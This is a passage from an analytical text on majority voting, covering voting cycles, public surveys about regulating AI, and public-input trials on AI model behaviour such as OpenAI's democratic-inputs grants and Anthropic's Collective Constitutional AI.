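The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the uncovered set there took up about 64 per cent of the Pareto set (the policies that cannot be changed without making somebody worse off). If outcomes had been scattered evenly over the Pareto set, about 18 of the 28 would have fallen inside the uncovered set. In the second arrangement the uncovered set took up only 18 per cent, so an even scatter would have left about 5 outcomes inside it. The actual count was 17, which is strong evidence that the theory predicts outcomes better than chance.

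The evidence from the larger groups is weaker, since only 20 of their 47 outcomes fell inside the uncovered set, or 29 counting near misses. A public ballot has more in common with these groups than with five people exchanging messages. Bianco and colleagues found that even policies inside the set were not necessarily stable, because a majority could still replace one with another.

### Fairness as a rival explanation

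A policy in the middle of the space usually gives everyone a fairly similar payment, so committees might choose it because it seems fair, without the strategic reasoning behind the uncovered set. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, separated the two explanations by keeping the uncovered set fixed while changing which policies gave members similar payments. The share of decisions inside the uncovered set was 94 per cent when those policies were also inside it and 4 per cent when they were outside.

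This is a serious problem for the view that strategic voting keeps committees in the centre. It also suggests that a sense of fairness can stabilise majority rule if voters can tell which outcomes are fair. Members of Fiorina and Plott's committees often assumed, wrongly, that everyone was on the same pay scale. If the central members gave in to pleas from those further out, the outer members could end up with considerably more money than the central ones. Voters on an AI rule would have similar trouble judging fairness, since few know what a licence would cost a hospital or a small developer.

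### Committees that decide again and again

An experiment in which each committee decides only once cannot show whether the committee would later change its decision. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, therefore reused two of Fiorina and Plott's preference arrangements and had each committee decide repeatedly. Over time, committees that had a core moved away from it. As in the earlier experiments, an empty core had no noticeable effect on behaviour.

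Sauermann then ran another experiment in Cologne to test whether conflict mattered more. Committees of five made 20 decisions in a row. In each round, the computer picked a random member, who could keep the current policy or propose one replacement. Everyone could see what each policy would pay every member. In half of the treatments, Sauermann moved four of the ideal points further apart, so that losing a vote cost more.

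Committees changed policy more when their members' ideal points were farther apart, whether or not there was a core. Removing the core did not make them less stable. William Riker had argued that dissatisfied losers drive policy change when there is no equilibrium. The experiment supports his claim that losers drive change, but not that this depends on the lack of an equilibrium. A company that has to comply with a voted rule may therefore predict future changes better from the distance between voters' ideal points than from Plott's condition.

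These experiments also leave out some sources of instability in real rules. The experimenters fix what each member wants and which two dimensions matter, so nobody can raise a new issue or persuade a colleague to want something else. Changing policy affects members only through their pay, whereas a provider may have to retrain a model.

### Looking for cycles in parliaments

Researchers who study legislatures have to estimate members' preferences. Bianco and colleagues describe work on three US Senate debates, in which amendments moved bills into the estimated uncovered set. In 1974, for example, the Democratic leadership introduced an education bill that was liberal on both funding and racial integration. The uncovered set was small and much more conservative than the bill on integration, and a series of amendments moved the bill into it.

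A parliament can also have a core when its parties vote as blocs. Before Israel changed its voting system in 1996, the fairly large and centrist Labor Party held a position in parliament that no majority could defeat, according to Bianco and colleagues. After the reform, small parties gained seats and the uncovered set grew. Parliament later restored the old system. The party positions are informed guesses, because they come from experts who answered survey questions as if they led the parties.

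Evidence for actual cycles is mixed. Browne and Hamm (1996) found signs of one in the French National Assembly's first debates on the electoral reform of 1951. Stratmann (1996) tested for cycles indirectly, using federal grants to US congressional districts from 1985 to 1990. Grant totals were less even across districts over the six years than in single years, with some districts repeatedly winning and others repeatedly losing. Shifting majorities should have made the six-year totals more even, since districts that lost in one year would have won in another. The result casts doubt on Miller's hope that shifting majorities give every loser a turn.

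### What to expect if every ranking is equally likely

Ranked ballots make cycles easier to find, because anyone with the full set can work out every pairwise majority. To judge whether cycles are common, researchers often start with an imaginary electorate in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking.

With three voters and three options, each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6³ = 216 combinations. A cycle needs three rankings that rotate the same order, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. There are two such sets, and the voters can hold the rankings in each set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. With more voters, this share rises towards 8.8 per cent.

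Adding options has a much larger effect. Simulations with 25 voters give the following chances that no option beats all the others.

| Options | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

Real voters' rankings follow patterns. Among people who favour a ban on searching for security flaws, for example, the second choice is more likely to be a licence than open access. Most models that include patterns like this produce far fewer cycles than models in which voters rank the options at random.

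### What recorded ballots show

Van Deemen's 2014 review covered 37 studies of 265 elections, large and small. Those elections contained 25 cycles, a rate of 9.4 per cent. The rate for elections in general is probably lower, because researchers have more reason to publish when they find a cycle.

Larger collections of ballots avoid some of this bias and usually give much lower figures.

| Source of the rankings | Voters in each contest | Share with a cycle |
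|---|---|---|
| 883 three-candidate contests, taken from 84 elections in the records of the Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| Three-candidate comparisons from the American National Election Studies, 1970 to 2004 | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |
| 189 ranked-choice elections in the United States, 2004 to 2022 | Varied | 0.5% (one election) |
| Non-political votes on an online voting service | At least 10 | 17% |
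| The same service | At least 100 | 2.1% |
| The same service | At least 300 | 1.2% |

The first two rows do not represent independent elections. Researchers produced the 883 contests by taking candidates three at a time from a much smaller number of elections. The American National Election Studies asked survey respondents to rate politicians on a scale, and researchers converted the ratings into rankings. Because such different sources agree, cycles are still unlikely to be common in large three-candidate contests.

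The online figures come from Andrew Myers, who runs the service and examined 10,354 votes. They are the most useful for stakeholder ballots because they show that cycles become much rarer as more people vote. A council of 20 organisations has much more reason to prepare for a cycle than a company that polls thousands of users.

This fall is possible because in most real electorates opinion leans one way on each pair of options. A small group can produce a cycle because a few unusual voters happen to take part, but in a large electorate such accidents tend to cancel out. The equal-rankings model, in which extra voters make cycles slightly more likely, assumes instead that all options are equally popular, so every pairwise contest is close in percentage terms however many people vote.

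Researchers compared 12 models with real three-candidate elections. The best fit was a spatial model, in which voters rank candidates by how close the candidates are to them. It predicts majority cycles in 5 per cent of elections with 100 voters, 0.5 per cent with 1,000 and 0.06 per cent with 10,000.

The large elections that did produce cycles were close. In the 2021 election for Minneapolis's Ward 2, three candidates beat one another in a circle by narrow margins. The same happened in a 2022 election for Oakland's school board, where 11,370 voters preferred one candidate to another and 11,322 had the opposite preference. If 25 of the first group had switched, the cycle would have disappeared. Organisers could break such a cycle by disregarding the narrowest majority, but when margins are this small, a few disputed ballots could decide which rule wins.

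Ballots also differ from preferences. Tactical voting can hide a real cycle or create a false one. Many voters also rank only a few options, so their views on the others are unknown.

### A short ballot can hide an empty core

A low rate of cycles in elections does not contradict the theorem that the core is usually empty when policies vary along two or more scales, because an election has only a few candidates and nobody can add another after seeing the count. People who write rules can keep proposing amendments, each designed to attract a new majority.

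The three blocs that earlier voted on the breadth of permitted uses and the strictness of checks show how both can be true. Suppose the ballot offers only the policies (5,3), (5,0) and (2,4). Two of the blocs prefer (2,4) to (5,3), and two prefer it to (5,0), so it is the Condorcet winner and a researcher examining the ballots would record no cycle. Now suppose somebody adds (9,5) and the blocs' preferences stay the same. Two blocs prefer (9,5) to (2,4), two prefer (2,4) to (5,0), and two prefer (5,0) to (9,5), so the four-option ballot has a cycle and no Condorcet winner.

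The election data suggest that a large public vote on a short, fixed list will probably have a Condorcet winner, although the organisers still need a voting method that picks it. The data give much less reason to expect one if anyone may propose amendments, or if voters choose among complete lists covering many use categories.

### Whether discussion makes cycles less likely

Discussion could prevent cycles even if it doesn't bring people closer to agreement. If it leads them to see a question on the same scale, their preferences may become single-peaked, which would rule out cycles.

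Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea using Deliberative Polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). In this type of mini-public, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again.

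Their measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on the same ordering of the options. In the original cycle among a ban, a licence and open access, any ordering of the three fits two of the three groups, so the measure is two thirds, the lowest possible value with three options. In the 40–35–25 ballots, where nobody ranked vetted access last, the measure is 100 per cent.

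List and colleagues found that the measure rose after deliberation, and rose more on issues that had received less public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the substance did not generally increase, so the rise was not just due to people adopting the same view. Discussion may therefore help most with a use category that has not yet become a familiar political dispute.

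A higher score makes a cycle less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose 50 voters rank the options, from best to worst, as ban, licence, open access. Another 50 rank them licence, open access, ban, and one voter ranks them open access, ban, licence. Only the last voter's ranking does not fit the common scale, so the score is 99 per cent. But the majorities still cycle, because the ban beats the licence by 51 to 50, the licence beats open access by 100 to 1, and open access beats the ban by 51 to 50.

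One voter can do this only because the two main camps are exactly the same size. An option remains the Condorcet winner if its margin over each other option, among voters who share a scale, is larger than the number of voters who don't share it.

A comparison before and after deliberation also cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing material. The material may supply the common scale, for example by presenting every option as more or less restrictive. This makes a stable majority more likely, but it may also distract voters from another question that matters to them, such as who would hold the licences.

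### Cycles in judgements of AI answers

There is no well-known count of cycles in human judgements of AI answers comparable to those from the election studies. Dong and colleagues found that more detailed reward models expose more cycles in preference data. But the number of cycles depends on the model, so it doesn't measure how often majorities of people cycle.

Training data are poorly suited to counting majority cycles. To find a cycle, researchers need at least three answers to the same request and enough people to judge all three pairs. Developers often collect only two answers to each request and one judgement between them, because this lets them cover more requests.

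Too few judgements can also create false cycles. Suppose people find three answers equally good, and a different group of annotators judges each pair. Either answer in a pair is then equally likely to win the majority. Two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles, so a quarter of such sets of answers would appear to cycle. If every annotator ranked all three answers instead, about 9 per cent at most would appear to cycle, because each person's own judgements would be consistent.

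Real but modest majorities are also easy to misread in small samples. If 55 per cent of the population prefer one answer to another, a random sample of 25 people will show the opposite majority about three times in ten. Researchers would need about 400 judgements of each pair for a 55 per cent majority to stand two standard errors above an even split. A set of three answers contains three pairs, so this would take 1,200 people if different people judged each pair. Having 400 people each rank all three answers would supply the same comparisons with a third of the participants. It would also show whether a cycle came from disagreement between people or from individuals who contradicted themselves when they judged the pairs one by one.

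## What surveys show about public preferences over AI uses

Whether a vote on AI rules settles on one policy depends on what voters want, and surveys are the main evidence about that. Most people in many countries want governments to regulate AI, but they agree much less about particular uses, which goals matter most and who should write the rules.

### Agreement that governments should do more

In June and July 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 US adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 per cent answered too little, 22 per cent about right and 8 per cent too much. Majorities of both Democrats (80 per cent) and Republicans (58 per cent) answered too little. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found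 similar views among likely voters in Georgia in October, when 82 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans agreed that the government should do more rather than let companies regulate themselves.

Many people also say they would put regulating AI ahead of developing it faster. About two thirds of the British public back tighter regulation of AI firms even if it slows innovation, according to Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI driven job disruption* (2026). In seven EU countries, 55 to 73 per cent of respondents said in 2025 that effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development, according to YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*.

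These majorities do not show which rule people prefer. Of the 100 voters who earlier split 40–35–25 among a ban, open access and vetted access, 65 wanted something stricter than open access. A pollster who asked them whether the government should do more would have found a majority close to the American one, but would not have learned whether they preferred the ban or vetted access.

### Eleven countries and three kinds of job loss

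The SCOaPP-11 survey tested how far support for strict AI rules depends on what AI does to jobs. It covered 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea and nine European countries: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The researchers' summary in Social Europe (2026) gives the fieldwork dates as both spring 2024 and 2024–2025, so the answers date from 2025 at the latest.

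In every country, a majority wanted an independent body to oversee generative AI, ranging from around 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in the United Kingdom. Support for strict government regulation of AI uses that replace workers was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses.

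Ideology predicted these answers better than any other personal characteristic the researchers examined, with people on the left favouring stricter rules. But the situation mattered at least as much. When new jobs appeared, the predicted level of regulation that people wanted fell below "moderate" in every ideological group except the left, where it was close to "moderate". Higher profits also reduced demand for regulation, but by less. Many respondents therefore seem to have weighed the job losses against any economic gain. If resentment of corporate profits had driven their answers, demand for strict rules would have risen with profits.

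A ballot on workplace AI cannot settle how many jobs will appear. Voters would have to guess, and a campaign could win votes by changing their guesses without changing what they value.

### Particular uses and competing goals

Americans' support for AI varies by use. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 74 per cent said AI should play a role in weather forecasting and 70 per cent said it should help detect financial crime. But 66 per cent said it should not judge whether two people could fall in love, and 60 per cent opposed any role in decisions about governing the country (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025). Their expectations of its effects also vary. In the Annenberg survey, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over ten years, while only 6 per cent expected one on personal privacy and data security.

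One poll on AI-controlled weapons offered a middle option. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 US adults that Morning Consult conducted for the think tank ITIF in February 2026. In it, 21 per cent supported developing and deploying such weapons, 49 per cent favoured research without deployment, and 30 per cent chose neither. If a ballot offered deployment, research only and a complete ban, research only would very likely be the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats each of the others one-on-one. It would start each contest with 49 votes in 100, just short of a majority, and would need only two more from people whose first choice was not in that contest. A yes-or-no vote on deployment would not have revealed this support for research only.

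People also rank the goals of regulation differently. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October 2026, found that about 8 in 10 US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, including majorities in both parties. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports less agreement on the other goals, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. If a rule protects workers but slows growth, the importance ratings do not show which goal a voter would give up.

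### Who should write the rules

US surveys find broad support for regulating AI but little confidence in the government to do it well. About three quarters of US voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 67 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

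Confidence in the government seems to depend on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. A proposal to give a government body power over AI could therefore lose majority support after an election even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

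People also disagree about which level of government should regulate AI. When the Annenberg researchers asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 per cent chose the federal government and 15 per cent the states, while a third were unsure. In the 11-country survey, national and international regulation had roughly equal support, and supporters of international regulation were divided between bodies such as the EU and global ones such as the United Nations.

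### Trade-offs in a conjoint experiment

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between proposals that differed in several features at once, so they could not simply agree with everything. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents compared three pairs of proposals each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

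Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This gap was roughly four times the one favouring governments over firms, or international over national rules. Because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs, the 12-point gap implies that respondents picked safety about 60 per cent of the time when the aims differed. A similar calculation implies that they picked governments over firms about 53 per cent of the time. The preference for safety is clear, but much less lopsided than in answers to questions that mention no alternative.

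Preferences about who should make the rules for AI varied by country and use. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred firms to governments, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while Americans were divided. On average, people wanted governments to write the rules for AI in policing and warfare, but they did not clearly prefer governments to firms for AI in the workplace.

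These averages have a property that matters for voting. A feature's score depends on how often proposals containing it beat randomly chosen rivals, which is also what a Borda count measures. The score can therefore favour a feature that most people would vote against. Suppose five voters consider four proposals:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Government, innovation | Government, safety | Firms, innovation | Firms, safety |
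| 2 | Government, safety | Firms, safety | Government, innovation | Firms, innovation |

If everyone judges all six pairs, the safety proposals win 16 of the 30 judgements and the innovation proposals win 14. But three of the five voters prefer innovation to safety, other things being equal, and "government, innovation" is the Condorcet winner. The two safety supporters affect these totals more because they put safety above everything else, while the other three care most about who writes the rule. Lundgren and Tallberg's results are good evidence that safety matters greatly to people on average, but weaker evidence of how a majority would vote.

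### One scale or several

If opinions lay on one line from strict to permissive, the median voter theorem would apply and majority rule would settle on a policy. The party split in the United States is some evidence that opinions do lie on such a line.

| Answer | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
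| Very concerned about the government using AI for mass surveillance of citizens | 53% | 59% | 48% | ITIF |
| Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 16% | 35% | ITIF |

Democrats are on the stricter side in every row. The same was true in March 2026, during a dispute over whether Anthropic could stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026), Democrats favoured letting companies restrict military use by 64 per cent to 10, while Republicans favoured letting the military use the tools as it wanted by 47 to 24. Democrats sided with a company against the government, although they are keener than Republicans on government regulation of AI. Many of them may support whichever body is likely to set the stricter limit.

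Other evidence does not fit a single scale. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference than other respondents for putting safety first, but a stronger preference for rules made by governments rather than companies. A single scale would have put them on the same side of both questions. Different attitudes also predicted different choices. People who saw AI as risky leaned more towards safety, and people who favoured international cooperation leaned more towards international rules.

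The evidence on political ideology is also mixed. Ideology was the strongest personal predictor in the 11-country survey but had no effect on general support for regulation or the choice of proposals in the conjoint experiment. The questions may explain part of the difference, since the 11-country survey asked about job losses. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that earlier research has found that views on AI often divide along left–right lines when labour or regulation is prominent. The countries also differed, and left and right may not mean the same thing in China or India as in Denmark.

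Factor analysis could directly test whether one scale describes people's preferences, by taking many answers from the same people and finding how few scales could account for them. Party averages are a poor substitute because they can fit a scale even when individual members' answers do not. On present evidence, one scale may be a fair approximation when Americans decide how tightly to limit a particular use of AI. A ballot that also asked who should regulate that use, and at what level, would probably require at least one more scale.

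### How far wording and time change the answers

Two questions in the same poll show the effect of wording. In March 2026, Morning Consult asked 2,200 US adults about AI in war on behalf of ARI, an advocacy group (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Three quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems", but only 57 per cent opposed ever letting AI weapons "decide on their own when to take a human life", and 29 per cent were in favour. At least 18 per cent of the sample therefore endorsed human judgement without rejecting weapons that decide alone. Some may want human judgement as a general rule with exceptions, but a campaigner could still choose the wording that gives the larger majority.

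Public preferences can also depend on what other countries are doing. In 2025, 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when the pollster Gallup asked them to suppose that another country was building such weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

Leaving out a middle answer can also change the results. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 per cent of US adults expected AI to affect society negatively over 20 years and 16 per cent positively, while 31 per cent expected equal amounts of both and 13 per cent were unsure. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll that asked whether AI was good or bad for society, in which 57 per cent said bad and 42 per cent said good. The dates and time frames differ, but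 much of the gap probably comes from people in the middle having to pick a side, as they would on a yes-or-no ballot.

Many people expect both harm and benefit from AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 per cent said it would have valuable ones, so at least 21 per cent must have said both.

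Americans' general attitudes to AI have been fairly steady since 2023. Pew Research Center regularly asks them how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and was again 52 per cent in June 2026 (*Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026).

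Views on a concrete local question can change much faster. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and summer 2026. The share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI changed too little to distinguish from chance. Most respondents answered both times, and the correlation between their two answers on data centres was only 0.55, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Some of that movement is noise from careless answers, but a close vote could still go differently a few months later.

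### Why polls rarely predict the winner

Most polls record one answer to each question, not a ranking of every option. In the 40–35–25 example, a poll of first choices would have given the same percentages for the honest and tactical ballots, although the honest ones had a Condorcet winner and the tactical ones produced a cycle. It would show which option wins under plurality, but not under instant runoff, the Borda count or any method based on pairwise majorities.

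Asking people for several priorities reveals only a little more about how they rank them than asking for one. AlgoSoc, a research programme, asked people in several countries to choose the top three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in every country, followed by economic well-being and national security. The answers do not show which of their three choices people would put first, or how they would order the aspects they did not choose.

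The conjoint data are better suited to counting majorities. The three features make eight possible proposals and 28 pairs. With 14,239 people judging three pairs for each field of use, each pair received roughly 1,500 judgements. That is enough to identify all but very close majorities in the pooled sample, and so to look for a cycle or a Condorcet winner. A single country's 2,000 respondents provide only about 220 judgements per pair, too few to be confident of a 55 per cent majority. The Borda count can be calculated from these pairwise totals alone, but instant runoff requires each person's complete ranking, which three comparisons among eight proposals cannot provide.

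## Trials in which the public voted on how AI models behave

Since 2023, AI companies have gone beyond opinion surveys by having people vote on how a model should behave, knowing that the company might use the result. OpenAI paid outside teams to test ways of voting, and Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had approved.

### OpenAI's ten grants

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting rules for AI systems democratically. The company supplied a list of questions, such as when an AI assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice, whether a model may identify people's race, gender or emotions from a picture, and which categories of content developers should restrict. Teams could also write their own questions, but OpenAI limited the grants to model behaviour because it could then test a changed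 model against the original. The programme excluded the economic effects of AI and the distribution of its benefits.

Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten. The winners had about three months, until 20 October 2023, to build a prototype and test it with at least 500 people.

Most teams had people vote on general principles. A University of Washington team instead described a particular case, such as a user who asks what to do about a guest who won't leave, and had participants choose between possible answers. It then varied details such as the length of the stay or the US state. The Meaning Alignment Institute used a chatbot to ask people for the reasons behind their views, summarised those reasons on cards and let participants vote on the cards. Its researchers hoped that people who disagreed about, for example, abortion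 advice would still agree on an underlying value.

Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the projects and interviewed several of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They doubt that such general values can direct a model. Republicans and Democrats may both accept that the wisdom of elders matters, but that gives a chatbot very little guidance on how to answer an ordinary request. Voting on specific cases avoids this vagueness, but somebody still has to choose the cases and decide how to treat a request that resembles none of them.

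The Collective Dialogues team looked for guidelines that opposing groups would all support. Every guideline the US participants produced, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). But requiring support in every party does not help a minority spread thinly across the parties. Each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting gave them outcomes they strongly disliked.

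OpenAI also reports that many teams found that public views changed often, even from one day to the next. It gives no figures, and some of the change may be sampling noise. If the public is evenly divided, two random samples of 100 people will differ by seven percentage points or more about a third of the time. Participants seem to have expected rules to change. A clause saying that the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise and AI improves won 85 per cent support on average.

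Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behave. A vote among a company's own users may therefore show more approval than a vote among everyone its models affect.

OpenAI had said at the start that finding better ways to reach answers mattered more than the answers themselves, and that the results were not binding "at least for now". In January 2024 it announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to steer models. It did not report that any of the ten projects had by then changed a model.

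### Comparing ballots in the Inclusive.AI experiment

One grant paid for a direct comparison of voting methods, reported in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026). Participants saw a picture that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". The picture raised a question from OpenAI's list of topics, whether a model should follow stereotypes about who does which job.

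Participants discussed the picture with a chatbot and with one another. They then divided voting tokens among four options: making no change to the model, using additional information about the user, tracking and applying the user's preferences, and adding specific flags and tags to requests. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues drew up these options from participants' discussions, according to *Inclusive.AI*, their report on the grant.

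The experiment compared two voting methods and two ways of distributing tokens. Some participants used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for an option takes more tokens than the one before. Others used what the researchers call ranked voting, although they too divided tokens among the options. Under each method, either all participants had the same number of tokens or a fifth of them held four fifths of the total, imitating the influence of early adopters.

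Under the 20/80 split, a favoured participant has 16 times as many tokens as an unfavoured one. If each token counts as one vote, the favoured fifth casts 80 per cent of the votes. Under quadratic voting, 16 times the tokens give only four times the votes. If everyone spreads their tokens in the same way, the favoured fifth casts half of the votes, so the method reduces the inequality considerably without removing it.

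The project's documents give different numbers of participants. The University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* gives 235, and the grant report gives 183. The peer-reviewed article and Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* give 177. The last figure has the best support because it is the sum of the group sizes listed in the article: 102 people in countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 blind people in the United States. All three figures are well below the 500 participants OpenAI required.

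The next table gives the average share of tokens that participants put on each option. Some rows do not add up to 100 per cent, presumably because some participants did not use all their tokens.

| Group | Voting method and tokens | No change | More user information | Track preferences | Flags and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | Quadratic, equal | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South | Quadratic, 20/80 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
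| Global South | Ranked, equal | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Global South | Ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind US users | Quadratic, equal | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind US users | Quadratic, 20/80 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind US users | Ranked, equal | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind US users | Ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Tracking preferences had the largest average share in all four Global South groups. Among blind participants, flags and tags came first in three groups and tracking preferences in the fourth. These averages count every participant equally, so they are not the official result where some participants held more tokens than others. The grant report concludes that different arrangements produced different winners.

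The evidence that the voting method affected the results is modest. In the Global South groups, people who used quadratic voting put about 11 percentage points less on additional user information, and the overall difference between the methods was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Among blind participants there was no detectable difference. When Sharma and colleagues allowed the effect of the voting method to vary with the token distribution, no result reached the usual 5 per cent threshold in either round. With only 18 to 27 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

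Token shares are also a poor measure of vote shares. Under quadratic voting, someone who spends 64 tokens on one option and 36 on another casts eight votes for the first and six for the second, so the first option gets 64% of the tokens but about 57% of the votes. The method could therefore change how people spend tokens without changing which options they prefer.

Participants liked the process. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.23 for being enjoyable or meaningful and 5.80 for trust that it would settle the question in line with public opinion. People who used quadratic voting rated their method about 0.4 points fairer than the others rated theirs on a five-point scale, but they gave the process lower marks for civil liberties and participatory democracy. The researchers asked more than 20 such questions, so about one would probably pass the 5 per cent significance threshold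 by chance. Equal tokens had a much clearer effect on one question. People with equal voting power rated themselves almost a point less likely to fear that the distribution would lead to unexpected outcomes.

### A second vote, on political video

In a follow-up study, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), 114 US residents judged how GPT-4 had interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They could vote to keep the current model, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to send feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions. The researchers took these options from pilot studies and used the same four combinations of voting method and token distribution as before.

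On average, participants in every group gave the most tokens to more facts (33 to 43 per cent) and the second most to analysis of emotions (24 to 31 per cent). Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but these averages provide little evidence of that. When one option is this far ahead, it will win under most methods. The choice of method matters more in close contests, such as the one between flags and tracking among the blind participants in the earlier experiment.

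Participants were fairly satisfied under all four arrangements, with averages between 3.89 and 4.17 out of 5. The group that combined quadratic voting with unequal tokens had the highest average. In the earlier experiment, participants found quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic. The two experiments asked different questions, and the new groups had only 27 to 30 members each, so neither trial shows that people reliably prefer one ballot. Unequal tokens again made people feel that political equality was weaker.

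The ten journalists whom the researchers interviewed thought GPT-4's summary was factually accurate but missed the tone of the debate, including the conflicts and personal attacks. The public cared most about factual clarity and neutrality. A stakeholder vote among journalists might therefore have chosen the emotional analysis, which came second in the public vote.

Some participants doubted that developers would act on their votes. The researchers accept the point and recommend government guidelines and later audits to check whether a vote has changed the model.

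### How Anthropic collected public principles

Anthropic's trial went as far as training a model. It used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to judge pairs of answers. These judgements replace human annotators' judgements about which answers are harmful. The public could therefore vote on the principles instead of comparing thousands of answers.

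*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation. CIP wanted the public to have a say because generative AI will affect how people work and communicate. It thought written principles would be easier to oversee democratically than earlier training methods.

The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and aimed for a sample representative in age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance it by race because the company did not track race. They also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, since pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans knew of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

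Participants voted on Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They included "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and one that put free speech ahead of preventing offence. After casting 30 votes, participants could add statements for others to vote on.

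The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. Huang and colleagues and Anthropic both report an average of 34, possibly because the votes were divided by the number of statements instead of the number of participants.

Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also rejected some proposals as impossible. For example, they removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. This also took a contested question about surveillance off the ballot. On average, participants voted on at most about one in seven of the remaining statements.

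### The group-aware consensus score

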